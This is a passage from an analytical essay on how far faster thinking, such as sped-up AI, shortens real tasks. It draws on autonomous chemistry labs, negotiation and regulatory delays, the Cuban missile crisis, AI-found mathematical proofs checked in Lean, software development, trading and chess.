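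*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such laboratory works. For each target material, software proposes up to five recipes based on published syntheses of similar materials. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and scan it with X-rays. Other software compares the scan with the expected pattern. If less than half of the product is the target, an algorithm uses the reactions seen so far to choose different ingredients or temperatures.

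By the corrected count, the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets. Recipes based on earlier publications produced 30 of them, and the algorithm that learned from failures found the other six. Existing knowledge contributed more than the algorithm, but the algorithm still saved experiments because it recorded which ingredients reacted to form what. When it could infer how a recipe would continue, it skipped the remaining tests, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

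The furnaces limit how quickly the loop can run. They warm up slowly so that certain ingredients react before they evaporate, then hold each batch at full temperature for four hours. For a recipe that needs 1,000°C, warming and holding take about seven hours in total, and then the samples have to cool. The X-ray scan takes eight minutes. Each furnace holds eight samples. Adding furnaces would let the laboratory make more materials, but it would not make any single material sooner.

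Four hours was also too short for some materials. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab clearly failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. Researchers reground some of these products by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained two more targets. People also loaded the ingredients, refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with equipment faults.

About 70% of the recipes failed to produce their targets, but a robotic laboratory can record every failure. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that published papers often leave out negative results, which makes the papers less useful for training AI. A record of failures could keep other laboratories from repeating them.

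### Simulation in place of measurement

The A-Lab's targets came from simulations of which combinations of atoms should be stable, which saved researchers from trying to make thousands of unstable ones. But in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), a Berkeley materials scientist says that simulating one crystal often takes days. Machine-learning models trained on the results of many such simulations are much faster. One project spent about $2.50 on electricity for each compound it identified, not counting the computers.

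Google researchers used a similar approach to predict 2.2 million new crystals. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, trying to make them all would take about 1,800 years. Predicting more candidates can therefore lengthen a laboratory's queue unless the predictions also identify which ones are most worth making. The $2.50 project narrowed its list to six candidates and reported one new crystal.

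Simulations can also contain errors that only an experiment reveals. Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of the A-Lab's failures to errors in the calculated stability of the targets. In one case, every attempt produced a familiar compound that was highly unstable according to the calculations. A better recipe couldn't have fixed this, because the target itself was probably unstable.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's discoveries

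Szymanski and colleagues originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials. Just over three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that it had made none. In their view, the software had misidentified most of the products, and the rest were already known.

Much of the problem came from simulations that placed each element at its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random, and the ordered and disordered versions can look almost identical in an X-ray scan. Leeman and colleagues thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials. They also criticised checking whether a scan fits the target without checking whether a mixture of known compounds explains it just as well.

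Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the study's authors, accepted that a person could analyse the scans better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36. The other four remained inconclusive.

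The A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but the correction came more than two years after publication. Some of that time went to mental work, such as fitting the X-ray patterns and searching old papers, that a chemist thinking at high speed could have done before publication. If the A-Lab's purpose was to discover materials, the bottleneck was checking the products rather than making them.

### Shorter cycles

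Some chemical laboratories run reactions as the ingredients flow through narrow tubes. Traditionally, the laboratory sets the conditions, waits for the flow to settle and then takes a measurement. In AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University explains that a ten-minute reaction can require a wait of 20 to 30 minutes for a single measurement.

In 2025 his team published a method that changes the conditions continuously and takes a reading every half second. According to Labcompare's *Study*, it produced at least ten times as much data as self-driving laboratories that waited for a steady flow. The study's figure compares it only with other automated laboratories, not with people. Consecutive readings also come from nearly identical conditions, so the data are less informative than their volume suggests. The method doesn't speed up the reactions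 themselves, so the first product of a ten-minute reaction still takes ten minutes to arrive.

Florit, Nandiwale and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic flow experiments for Bayesian optimization of a single process objective*, combined this kind of data collection with Bayesian optimisation. Another system, PoLARIS, uses tiny flowing droplets as separate reactors. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, an average of one every six minutes, to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter. At this pace, a person who spent an hour on each result would be the main bottleneck, so faster thinking is much more valuable when experiments are short.

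### Language models in the loop

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, to a robotic laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The process adds DNA and chemicals to an extract from broken-open bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed about 29,500 different recipes over six rounds in six months. The best one produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

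We can't tell from the 40% saving how much GPT-5's choices contributed. The study compares GPT-5's recipes with one from another group, not with those that chemists or a simple optimiser would have found using the same robots. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but by then Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the $698 recipe. In the first three rounds, another language model scored the designs before the team chose which to run, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. Costs kept falling when the team chose at random from GPT-5's valid designs.

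Each recipe usually had to incubate for 20 hours. Six incubations in a row would take only five days, so most of the six months was spent on other things. The laboratory had to process 480 plates, each with 384 small wells. Staff prepared and loaded the chemicals, bought the extra ones GPT-5 suggested, and wrote the robots' operating instructions. They also retested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes, which produced the $422 figure. The last three rounds took two months in total, so much of the earlier delay was probably avoidable.

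AI is beginning to take over the job of writing instructions for robots. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goals into robot instructions but still needs an expert to supervise it.

In October 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one gave an AI system more freedom by letting it choose the research question. The system combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's software and robots. ITHome's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that within three days it proposed a way to join two common molecular building blocks by removing a single nitrogen atom. It later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and human chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready six days after that.

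Nearly all the experiments failed because their recipes combined two starting materials that reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. One recipe without that combination worked. After the system replaced the problem ingredients, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, and the team had a broadly useful reaction a month after starting.

Planning the 384 experiments a hundred times faster would have saved less than half an hour, while an extra day spent checking the ingredients for conflicts might have saved more than a week. A small pilot batch might also have exposed the problem. Large parallel designs can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone sees a result.

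Piotr Byrski, the head of Molecule.one, says that automating one part of a laboratory creates new bottlenecks around it, so the overall benefit is small. Molecule.one tried to avoid this by developing its robots and software together.

### Cells that grow and samples that age

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. This has let AI systems make progress on problems open for decades by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

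A robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden works with brewer's yeast, one of the most convenient organisms to study. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the laboratory generated 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, but the researchers chose to test only those involving five of the amino acids. Robots moved the liquids and grew the yeast, but people still did some of the physical work.

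Yeast cells can double in about 90 minutes, so a culture can grow a thousandfold in 15 hours. Many human cells take about a day to double, so the same growth takes ten days. A robot can tend hundreds of cultures at once and measure them overnight, but it can't make the cells divide faster. It saves the most time where people cause the delay, for example when a culture finishes over the weekend and would otherwise wait for staff to return on Monday.

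Slow experiments also make adaptive designs less useful. Suppose a test runs a battery through 1,000 charge-discharge cycles of four hours each, so it lasts 167 days. Adesiji and colleagues list a benchmark in which an algorithm found long-lasting batteries with a fifth as many tests as random search. If the algorithm needed ten tests instead of 50 and ran them one after another, the search would take more than four and a half years. A laboratory with room for 50 batteries could test them all in under six months. The laboratory would do better to use its extra thinking to choose a good set of 50 before it starts, or to find an early measurement that predicts how long a battery will last.

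## How much do other people and institutions slow a fast strategist?

Strategy here means planning and acting among other people, whether by negotiating, persuading, building coalitions, seeking permission or competing. Most of it consists of moves and replies, and faster thinking shortens only the time before the strategist's own moves. A good argument might still persuade an official to reply sooner, which isn't possible with a physical process such as battery aging.

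Suppose a negotiator thinks for an hour before each offer and the other side takes a week to answer. Each round lasts 169 hours, so *f* is 0.006. Thinking 100 times faster saves 59 minutes a round, or about 0.6% of the time, which is half a day over 12 rounds. If the other side answered in six days instead of seven, the talks would finish 12 days sooner.

### How long institutions take

Trade talks and environmental permits are among the better-documented examples. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports a count of US trade deals made by the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank. In *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, Moser and Rose timed regional agreements from the announcement of talks to the final deal. The environmental figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For comparison, the last row gives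 the journal review time cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues.

| Process | Sample | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US trade deals with one country | 20 deals | 1.5 years on average to agree, over 3.5 to reach implementation |
| Regional trade agreements | 88 agreements, 1988–2009 | 28 months on average |
| US environmental impact statements | Final statements issued in 2024 | Median of 2.2 years |
| Shorter US environmental assessments | Transport assessments begun and completed in 2021–2023 | 9.6 months on average |
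| Journal peer review | One study | 17 weeks |

The figure for shorter assessments is probably too low, because the sample leaves out any that took more than three years.

None of these figures separates thinking from waiting. Officials and consultants have to write an environmental impact statement, and faster writers would save some of the 2.2 years. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, couldn't subtract the periods when work had stopped, because agencies hadn't consistently recorded them. A slow review also doesn't always delay the project. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. If a project is also waiting for funding, a faster review might not speed it up at all.

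Moser and Rose found that trade talks take significantly longer when they involve more countries. Part of the reason may be that a larger group is more likely to include a country that responds slowly. If each of 20 countries independently has a 90% chance of answering within a week, the chance that all of them do is 12%. The 1947 round of world trade talks took eight months with 19 members, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months with 125. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the extra members explain only some of the difference.

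### Delays that do useful work

Some waits give people time to object, check or consult. In US federal courts, a defendant normally has 21 days to answer a complaint. For large public contracts, EU rules usually give companies at least 30 days to submit electronic bids in an open competition. After choosing a winner, the buyer has to wait at least ten days before signing, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision.

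Trade talks contain many such waits. According to The Dispatch, negotiators show draft terms to their superiors and to affected businesses before closing each chapter. Congress then has to approve the finished agreement. GantNews reported before Brexit that US law at the time required the government to tell Congress 90 days before starting talks and 180 days before signing a deal. A federal commission then had 105 days to estimate the economic effects. These periods total 375 days, although the second could overlap with the talks.

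In other cases, a request simply waits in a queue. GitLab, a software company, describes a case in which internal auditors asked a business for routine evidence about three of its systems, due in two or three days. After 24 days, the request had passed through more than 15 people and the auditors still had nothing. Retrieving the settings took only minutes, but nobody knew who was responsible for them. GitLab sells tools for coordinating software work, so it had a reason to pick a striking example.

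One way to tell useful delay from queueing is to ask what anyone would lose without the wait. Nobody would have lost anything if the audit had taken a day, but residents given only a day to read the plans for a new motorway might miss a serious problem.

Many waits are only partly required by law. US agencies must wait at least 30 days between publishing a final environmental statement and making a decision, but the median wait is 2.8 months. The Council on Environmental Quality attributes the extra time to something other than the legal minimum, which could be a queue, a funding problem or a political dispute. The median time to complete a statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Unless the later projects were simpler, much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

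Trust is harder to speed up because it depends on a track record, which thinking faster doesn't lengthen. Suppose you think a new partner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable one would break a promise in 10% of months. After six months without a broken promise, Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the partner is reliable at 65%. It takes two years to reach 93%. A strategist in a hurry could instead offer a deposit or agree to inspections, so that the other side needs less trust.

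### Making use of the wait

A fast mind can prepare for many possible replies. Suppose the other side has five likely answers to each offer, and it takes an hour to plan a response to each. Planning for the next answer takes five hours, and planning for the next two takes 30, because each of the first five answers could lead to five more. A person who works 40 hours in the week before the reply arrives can plan two rounds ahead. A mind running day and night at 100 times human speed has the equivalent of 16,800 hours in the same week, which is enough for five rounds. It does 420 times as much thinking but plans only three rounds further. Its plans are also useless if the other side does something that wasn't on the list.

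Preparation improves a negotiator's moves more than it speeds up the talks, but better moves can save a lot of time if they reduce the number of rounds. An offer that addresses three objections at once might save two rounds, or two weeks. Thinking instantly in each round would save that much only after more than 300 rounds. Finding such an offer depends on knowing what the other side wants, and sometimes the only way to learn that is to make an offer and wait for the response.

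A fast strategist can also negotiate with many people at once. If each round takes an hour of thought and each reply takes a week, a person working 40 hours a week can keep 40 negotiations going, while the fast mind can keep 16,800 going. This helps most when the strategist needs only one of the other parties to agree. If each of 20 possible partners has a 10% chance of saying yes, approaching them one a week takes almost nine weeks on average. Approaching all of them in the first week gives an 88% chance of at least one yes by the end of that week. But the possible partners may talk to each other, and if they all receive thousands of proposals from fast minds, their replies will probably take longer than a week.

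The United States tried something like this in 2025, without relying on fast minds. In April it paused new tariffs for 90 days to give other countries time to negotiate, and a White House adviser spoke of 90 possible deals in 90 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days* (2025) reports that more than 50 countries asked for talks, but only two deals had emerged by 7 July. One was preliminary. The other, with Britain, was five pages long and was mostly a framework for later talks. Trade negotiations take 917 days on average, so it isn't surprising that the quick deals postponed so much. It isn't clear whether American officials lacked staff time or were mainly waiting for other governments. A fast AI would have helped much more in the first case.

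Speed also helps when events are sudden and the first to act gains an advantage. If a company unexpectedly puts itself up for sale, a buyer who can prepare a sound offer in an hour may win before rivals have read the accounts. In a crisis, a quick answer might arrive before the other side changes its mind.

### Slow letters in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and sent its navy to stop further weapons from arriving. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated largely by letter. The historian Serhii Plokhy explains in the JFK Library podcast episode *Black Saturday* (2022) that a letter could take up to 24 hours to translate, encode, decode and deliver.

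On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev suggested a settlement in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. A messenger delivered his letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), to the US embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. According to the State Department's note on the letter, it went to the White House at 9:15 that evening, eleven and a half hours later.

In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, recalls that the group studied the letter late into the night and agreed to meet again in the morning. By then there was a second letter, which added a demand that American missiles leave Turkey. According to *JFK: The Last Speech*, the Soviet leadership had broadcast it on the radio because Khrushchev feared an invasion and didn't want to wait for translation and the telegraph. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked how anyone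 could negotiate with a man "who changes his deal before we even get a chance to reply".

The White House sent *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), its answer to the first letter, at 8:05 p.m. on Saturday. That was almost 23 hours after the first letter arrived, about twice as long as the letter had taken to get there. The White House spent some of that time on the second letter and other emergencies, but it spent much of it reading and debating, which a fast mind could have shortened.

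A fast strategist might have had an answer ready by 10 p.m. on Friday, which was 5 a.m. on Saturday in Moscow. An ordinary diplomatic message could still have arrived after the Soviet broadcast 12 hours later, but a radio announcement would have arrived in time. Plokhy says Khrushchev decided to ask for more when he woke up and found that the Americans hadn't invaded. A quick public acceptance might have settled the crisis on his original terms, or convinced him that Kennedy was desperate for a deal.

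Kennedy's advisers took the second letter to mean that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev. The historian Max Hastings says in the podcast that Khrushchev himself had kept changing his position. The advisers lacked information about the Kremlin, and they couldn't get it by thinking about the letters for longer.

President Kennedy also used delay deliberately. Earlier that week he let a Soviet tanker through the blockade, though many of his advisers opposed it, because he wanted to give Khrushchev "time to consider". After a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane on Saturday, military leaders pressed him to strike back at once, but he preferred to find out first who had ordered the shot. A fast adviser could also have recommended waiting, but probably not if its main goal had been to act before the other side.

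On Saturday evening, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw his own. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), the president said he was replying to the broadcast at once, although the official text hadn't reached him.

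The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. President Kennedy (1963) said that fast-moving events required "quick, dependable communications". The line could cut delivery time from hours to minutes, but leaders would still need time to decide what to say.

### When the other side also uses fast AI

Delays shrink if everyone involved can think faster. Suppose the other side in the 12-round negotiation spends two days of each week analysing the offer and five days getting a minister to consult colleagues and approve a reply. The table shows how long the talks take, ignoring the hour of thought before each offer.

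| Arrangement on the other side | Days for 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| People do the analysis, and the minister approves every reply | 84 |
| Fast AI does the analysis, and the minister approves every reply | 60 |
| Fast AI does the analysis, and the minister approves every fourth reply | 15 |
| The minister sets limits at the start and approves only the final text | 10 |

Faster analysis saves 24 days, but letting the AI send most replies without approval saves another 45 or 50. The last two rows are optimistic, because a minister would probably need longer to check several rounds of bargaining than a single reply.

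The same problem already appears inside companies. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, a chief executive's account of his own work, describes running between five and 20 AI agents at once. Each works for a couple of minutes and then needs him to make a decision. On a good day he can manage about six. To explain the limit, Danjou borrows a ratio from research on drone operators:

number of agents one person can direct = time an agent can usefully work alone / time it needs from the person

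If an agent can work alone for two minutes and each decision takes a person 20 seconds, one person can manage six agents. If the agents become ten times faster but still need as many decisions, each can work alone for only 12 seconds, and the person can't keep up with even one, because they can still make at most three decisions a minute. This is only one manager's experience, but the data Liang cites on software companies suggest the same.

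Danjou suggests letting agents do proven work unsupervised and bring only risky choices to a person. He also recommends shorter summaries so that people can make each decision faster. AI can also help find avoidable waits. In GitLab's example, an agent read the email chain and worked out where the audit request had stalled. The company still had to decide who was responsible for each system.

Some decisions will probably stay with people even when AI can make them well. The law may require people to decide, as when Congress has to approve a trade agreement. Citizens and shareholders also want someone they can question, sue or dismiss if a decision goes wrong. And a government may be reluctant to let any AI, its own or another country's, commit it to anything important before that AI has a long record of good decisions.

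People may even add delays where machines already deal with each other at high speed. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. Computers could keep trading, but the pause gives people time to find out what has happened.

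## Where does faster thinking pay off almost in full?

Faster thinking speeds up a whole task almost in proportion when three conditions hold: the work is digital, so nobody waits for materials or living things; feedback on each attempt is fast and clear; and people can use the result without anyone else's consent. Few tasks fully meet all three, and even a short wait can remove most of the gain from very fast thinking.

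Suppose a programmer thinks for an hour before each test of a program. If the test takes 36 seconds, *f* is 0.99, and a mind 100 times faster finishes each round about 50 times as fast. If the test takes ten minutes, the same mind is only 6.6 times as fast. AI research is digital too, but many of its experiments need hours or weeks of scarce computing power.

### Mathematics

Pure mathematics comes closest to meeting the conditions. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI says it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it.

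According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It told some groups of AI agents to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. Staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved more agents from other problems, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

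The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If all 10,000 ran for the whole 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as a person talks. Much of the speed therefore came from the number of agents, and no single agent had to think thousands of times faster than a human.

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent about a year on a similar approach with the help of language models. According to Scientific American, they solved a version of the frictionless problem on 15 August. Their year isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 50 hours, because the two teams solved different versions and the rumours gave OpenAI reason to think the prize problems were within reach.

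### What proof checkers change

Until recently, checking a proof required another mathematician to follow it. Lean is a programming language for writing statements and proofs so precisely that software can check every step. People then only have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they care about.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how much time faster thinking can save. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found in about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

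The communities checked that the statement was the one experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the code compiled without errors on dozens of people's computers. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took about 28 minutes and another about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

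Any one checker may have a bug, so using several matters. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw that let Lean accept a false proof. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Checkers also need the whole proof. On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge joined Buckmaster in claiming a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that this proof depends on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released.

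Translating a proof into Lean used to be very slow, but AI has sped that up too. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to translate the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude agents translated it in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

A Lean check shows that a theorem is true, but the accompanying paper may still contain a faulty argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrated this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They gave a chatbot a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code passed the check.

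Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes. At one point the written paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean code needs five, so the paper claims more than the code proves. Bastounis and his co-authors don't say that the written proof is wrong, but a mathematician who borrowed the four-derivative estimate would be relying on a result that Lean hadn't checked.

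### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given its model roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to.

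Checking has gone more slowly. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication, because a sign error in one had spoiled two others, and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in the proofs not checked in Lean.

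At six hours per manuscript, about what reviewers spent per round in the biomedical figures, one reviewer would need 108 forty-hour weeks to get through the whole set. A difficult proof can take far longer to review. Reviewers also have to decide which results deserve their time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

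More Lean proofs would reduce this load, but they wouldn't explain the results. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians thought the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Mathematicians were still trying to follow it at the end of October, about 58 days after the agents started. Finding and formally checking the proof had taken 105 hours, less than 8% of that time. Even an instant proof would have saved only those 105 hours for someone who wants to understand the result.

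The same is true of the Riemann proof. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all of it. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and mainly wanted to know why it was true. The Clay Institute won't consider awarding a prize until at least two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept the proof.

Sometimes people hold a result back before anyone can study it. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

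The remaining wait in mathematics therefore depends on what the result is for. A programmer who needs a proof that some code is correct can use it as soon as a checker accepts it, but a mathematician who wants new ideas has to wait until someone understands and explains the proof. A fast AI could help explain it, but people would still have to read the explanation at their own speed.

### Software

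Some programming jobs start with a clear standard for checking the result. One is porting, which means moving a program to another language or system while keeping its behaviour the same. The old version defines what the new one should do, and automated tests can quickly show where they differ. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is an average of about 34 lines a minute, day and night, far more than anyone could type.

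Even then, tests cover only the situations someone thought of. Users may take months to find the remaining faults, and Sandberg's point about the interval between failures applies to those faults no matter how quickly the port was written.

Most software work has no old version to compare with, and more of it depends on other people. He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests (proposed changes to a program) reached 2.09 times baseline per developer. Colleagues usually review each request before accepting it, and doubling the number of requests can more than double the wait. Suppose reviewers were busy for 45% of the time they had set aside for reviews. With 2.09 times as many requests, they would be busy for 94% of it. In the simple queueing model used earlier for chip factories, the average request would take about nine times as long to get through review. Reviewers could avoid this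 by setting aside more time or letting AI review the simpler changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, Amdahl's formula implies that coding took 36% of the time needed for a release. Even instant coding would then make releases only 1.56 times more frequent. This estimate is rough because 180% is the largest rise in activity, and some of the extra code may not have been meant for release.

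Both studies measured tools that speed up part of a developer's job. A sped-up human-level AI would speed up more of the work leading to a release, but it would still have to wait for customers to say what they wanted and to try the product. Customers may not want many more products either, since Demirer and his co-authors found no matching rise in downloads.

Computer security is another largely digital field. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models succeeded in about half of their attempts at apprentice-level security tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. However, a quickly written fix protects people only once they install it.

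### Markets and chess

Trading and chess are digital and give clear results, but they are also contests, so the value of speed depends on how fast everyone else is. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved, a fast trader could profit before the other caught up. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and seven in 2011, yet the profit from it barely changed. Traders had become much faster, but they were mostly competing with each other for the same money.

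One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Once every serious rival uses such a cable, none of them has an advantage, but a firm that gives it up will lose. Better thinking can't remove the rest of the delay, because light takes almost four thousandths of a second to cover the distance one way. Slower investors wait longer. Someone who buys shares in a drug company because its drug looks promising may finish the analysis in a minute, but still has to wait for the trial.

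Chess gives a better measure of what extra thought is worth. Players' ratings predict how many points they will score against each other, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

*D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, matched versions of it that looked different distances ahead. Looking one half-move further added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score 76%. But each further half-move takes about five or six times as long to search, so a computer 30 times faster can look about two half-moves further, which adds about 400 points and raises its score to 91%. If its opponent also becomes 30 times faster, the expected score returns to 50%. Later programs gained less from each further half-move as they searched more deeply.

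Strong human chess players can keep much of their strength with far less time to think. Gobet and Simon (1996) examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several strong opponents at once and had much less time for each move. He played only about 100 points below his usual rating, which corresponds to scoring 36% against himself at full strength. Much of his skill must have come from recognising good moves quickly. A weaker player might not recognise those moves even with many times as long, so a fast thinker of ordinary ability could still lose to a slower, better player.

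### Do more agents help as much as faster ones?

In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that adding AI agents helps people solve many problems sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable. The Navier–Stokes result had encouraged a more optimistic view, that a large enough group of agents could solve almost anything.

A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on any day, so it needs 100 days on average. If 100 agents try independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds on the first day. Now suppose that each step up in difficulty makes success ten times less likely. In the time one agent needs for the original problem, ten agents can solve a problem one step harder, 100 agents can solve one two steps harder, and 10,000 agents can solve one only four steps harder. Copies of one model may do even worse,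 because they tend to miss the same ideas.

Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger groups fits this pattern or a weaker one, although he would like more data. He contrasts it with forecasts of rapid AI progress in which extra agents add far more. Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Small differences in such assumptions have very large effects when groups are large. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows with the square root of their number, but 1,024 times as many if it grows with the tenth root.

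He replies that the 10,000 agents OpenAI ran on Navier–Stokes don't refute him, because we also need to know what the additional ones contributed. OpenAI hasn't reported whether 100 or 1,000 agents with the same model and hints would have found the proof. The frictionless problem took up to 5,000 agent-hours and Navier–Stokes up to 880,000, but the second group started with the first group's solution and later switched to a better-trained model. The larger effort cost millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, so the number of agents needed matters to anyone hoping to repeat it.

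Noah Smith, an economist who republished the essay on his blog, finds the argument interesting but isn't sure how much it matters while the underlying AI models keep improving quickly. A group of better agents could solve harder problems even if adding more agents helped little. OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages and built on each other's results, which the model of independent attempts leaves out. Naam accepts that better ways of dividing problems would change his conclusion.

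His argument applies less directly to one mind that thinks very fast. Suppose a proof needs 20 ideas, each building on the last, and a skilled mathematician takes a month to find each one. A mind 100 times faster would finish in about six days. A hundred mathematicians at normal speed could keep up only if the month of work behind each idea consisted of trying unrelated approaches, which they could divide among themselves, rather than one long calculation.

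## What limits the speed-up of AI research by AI?

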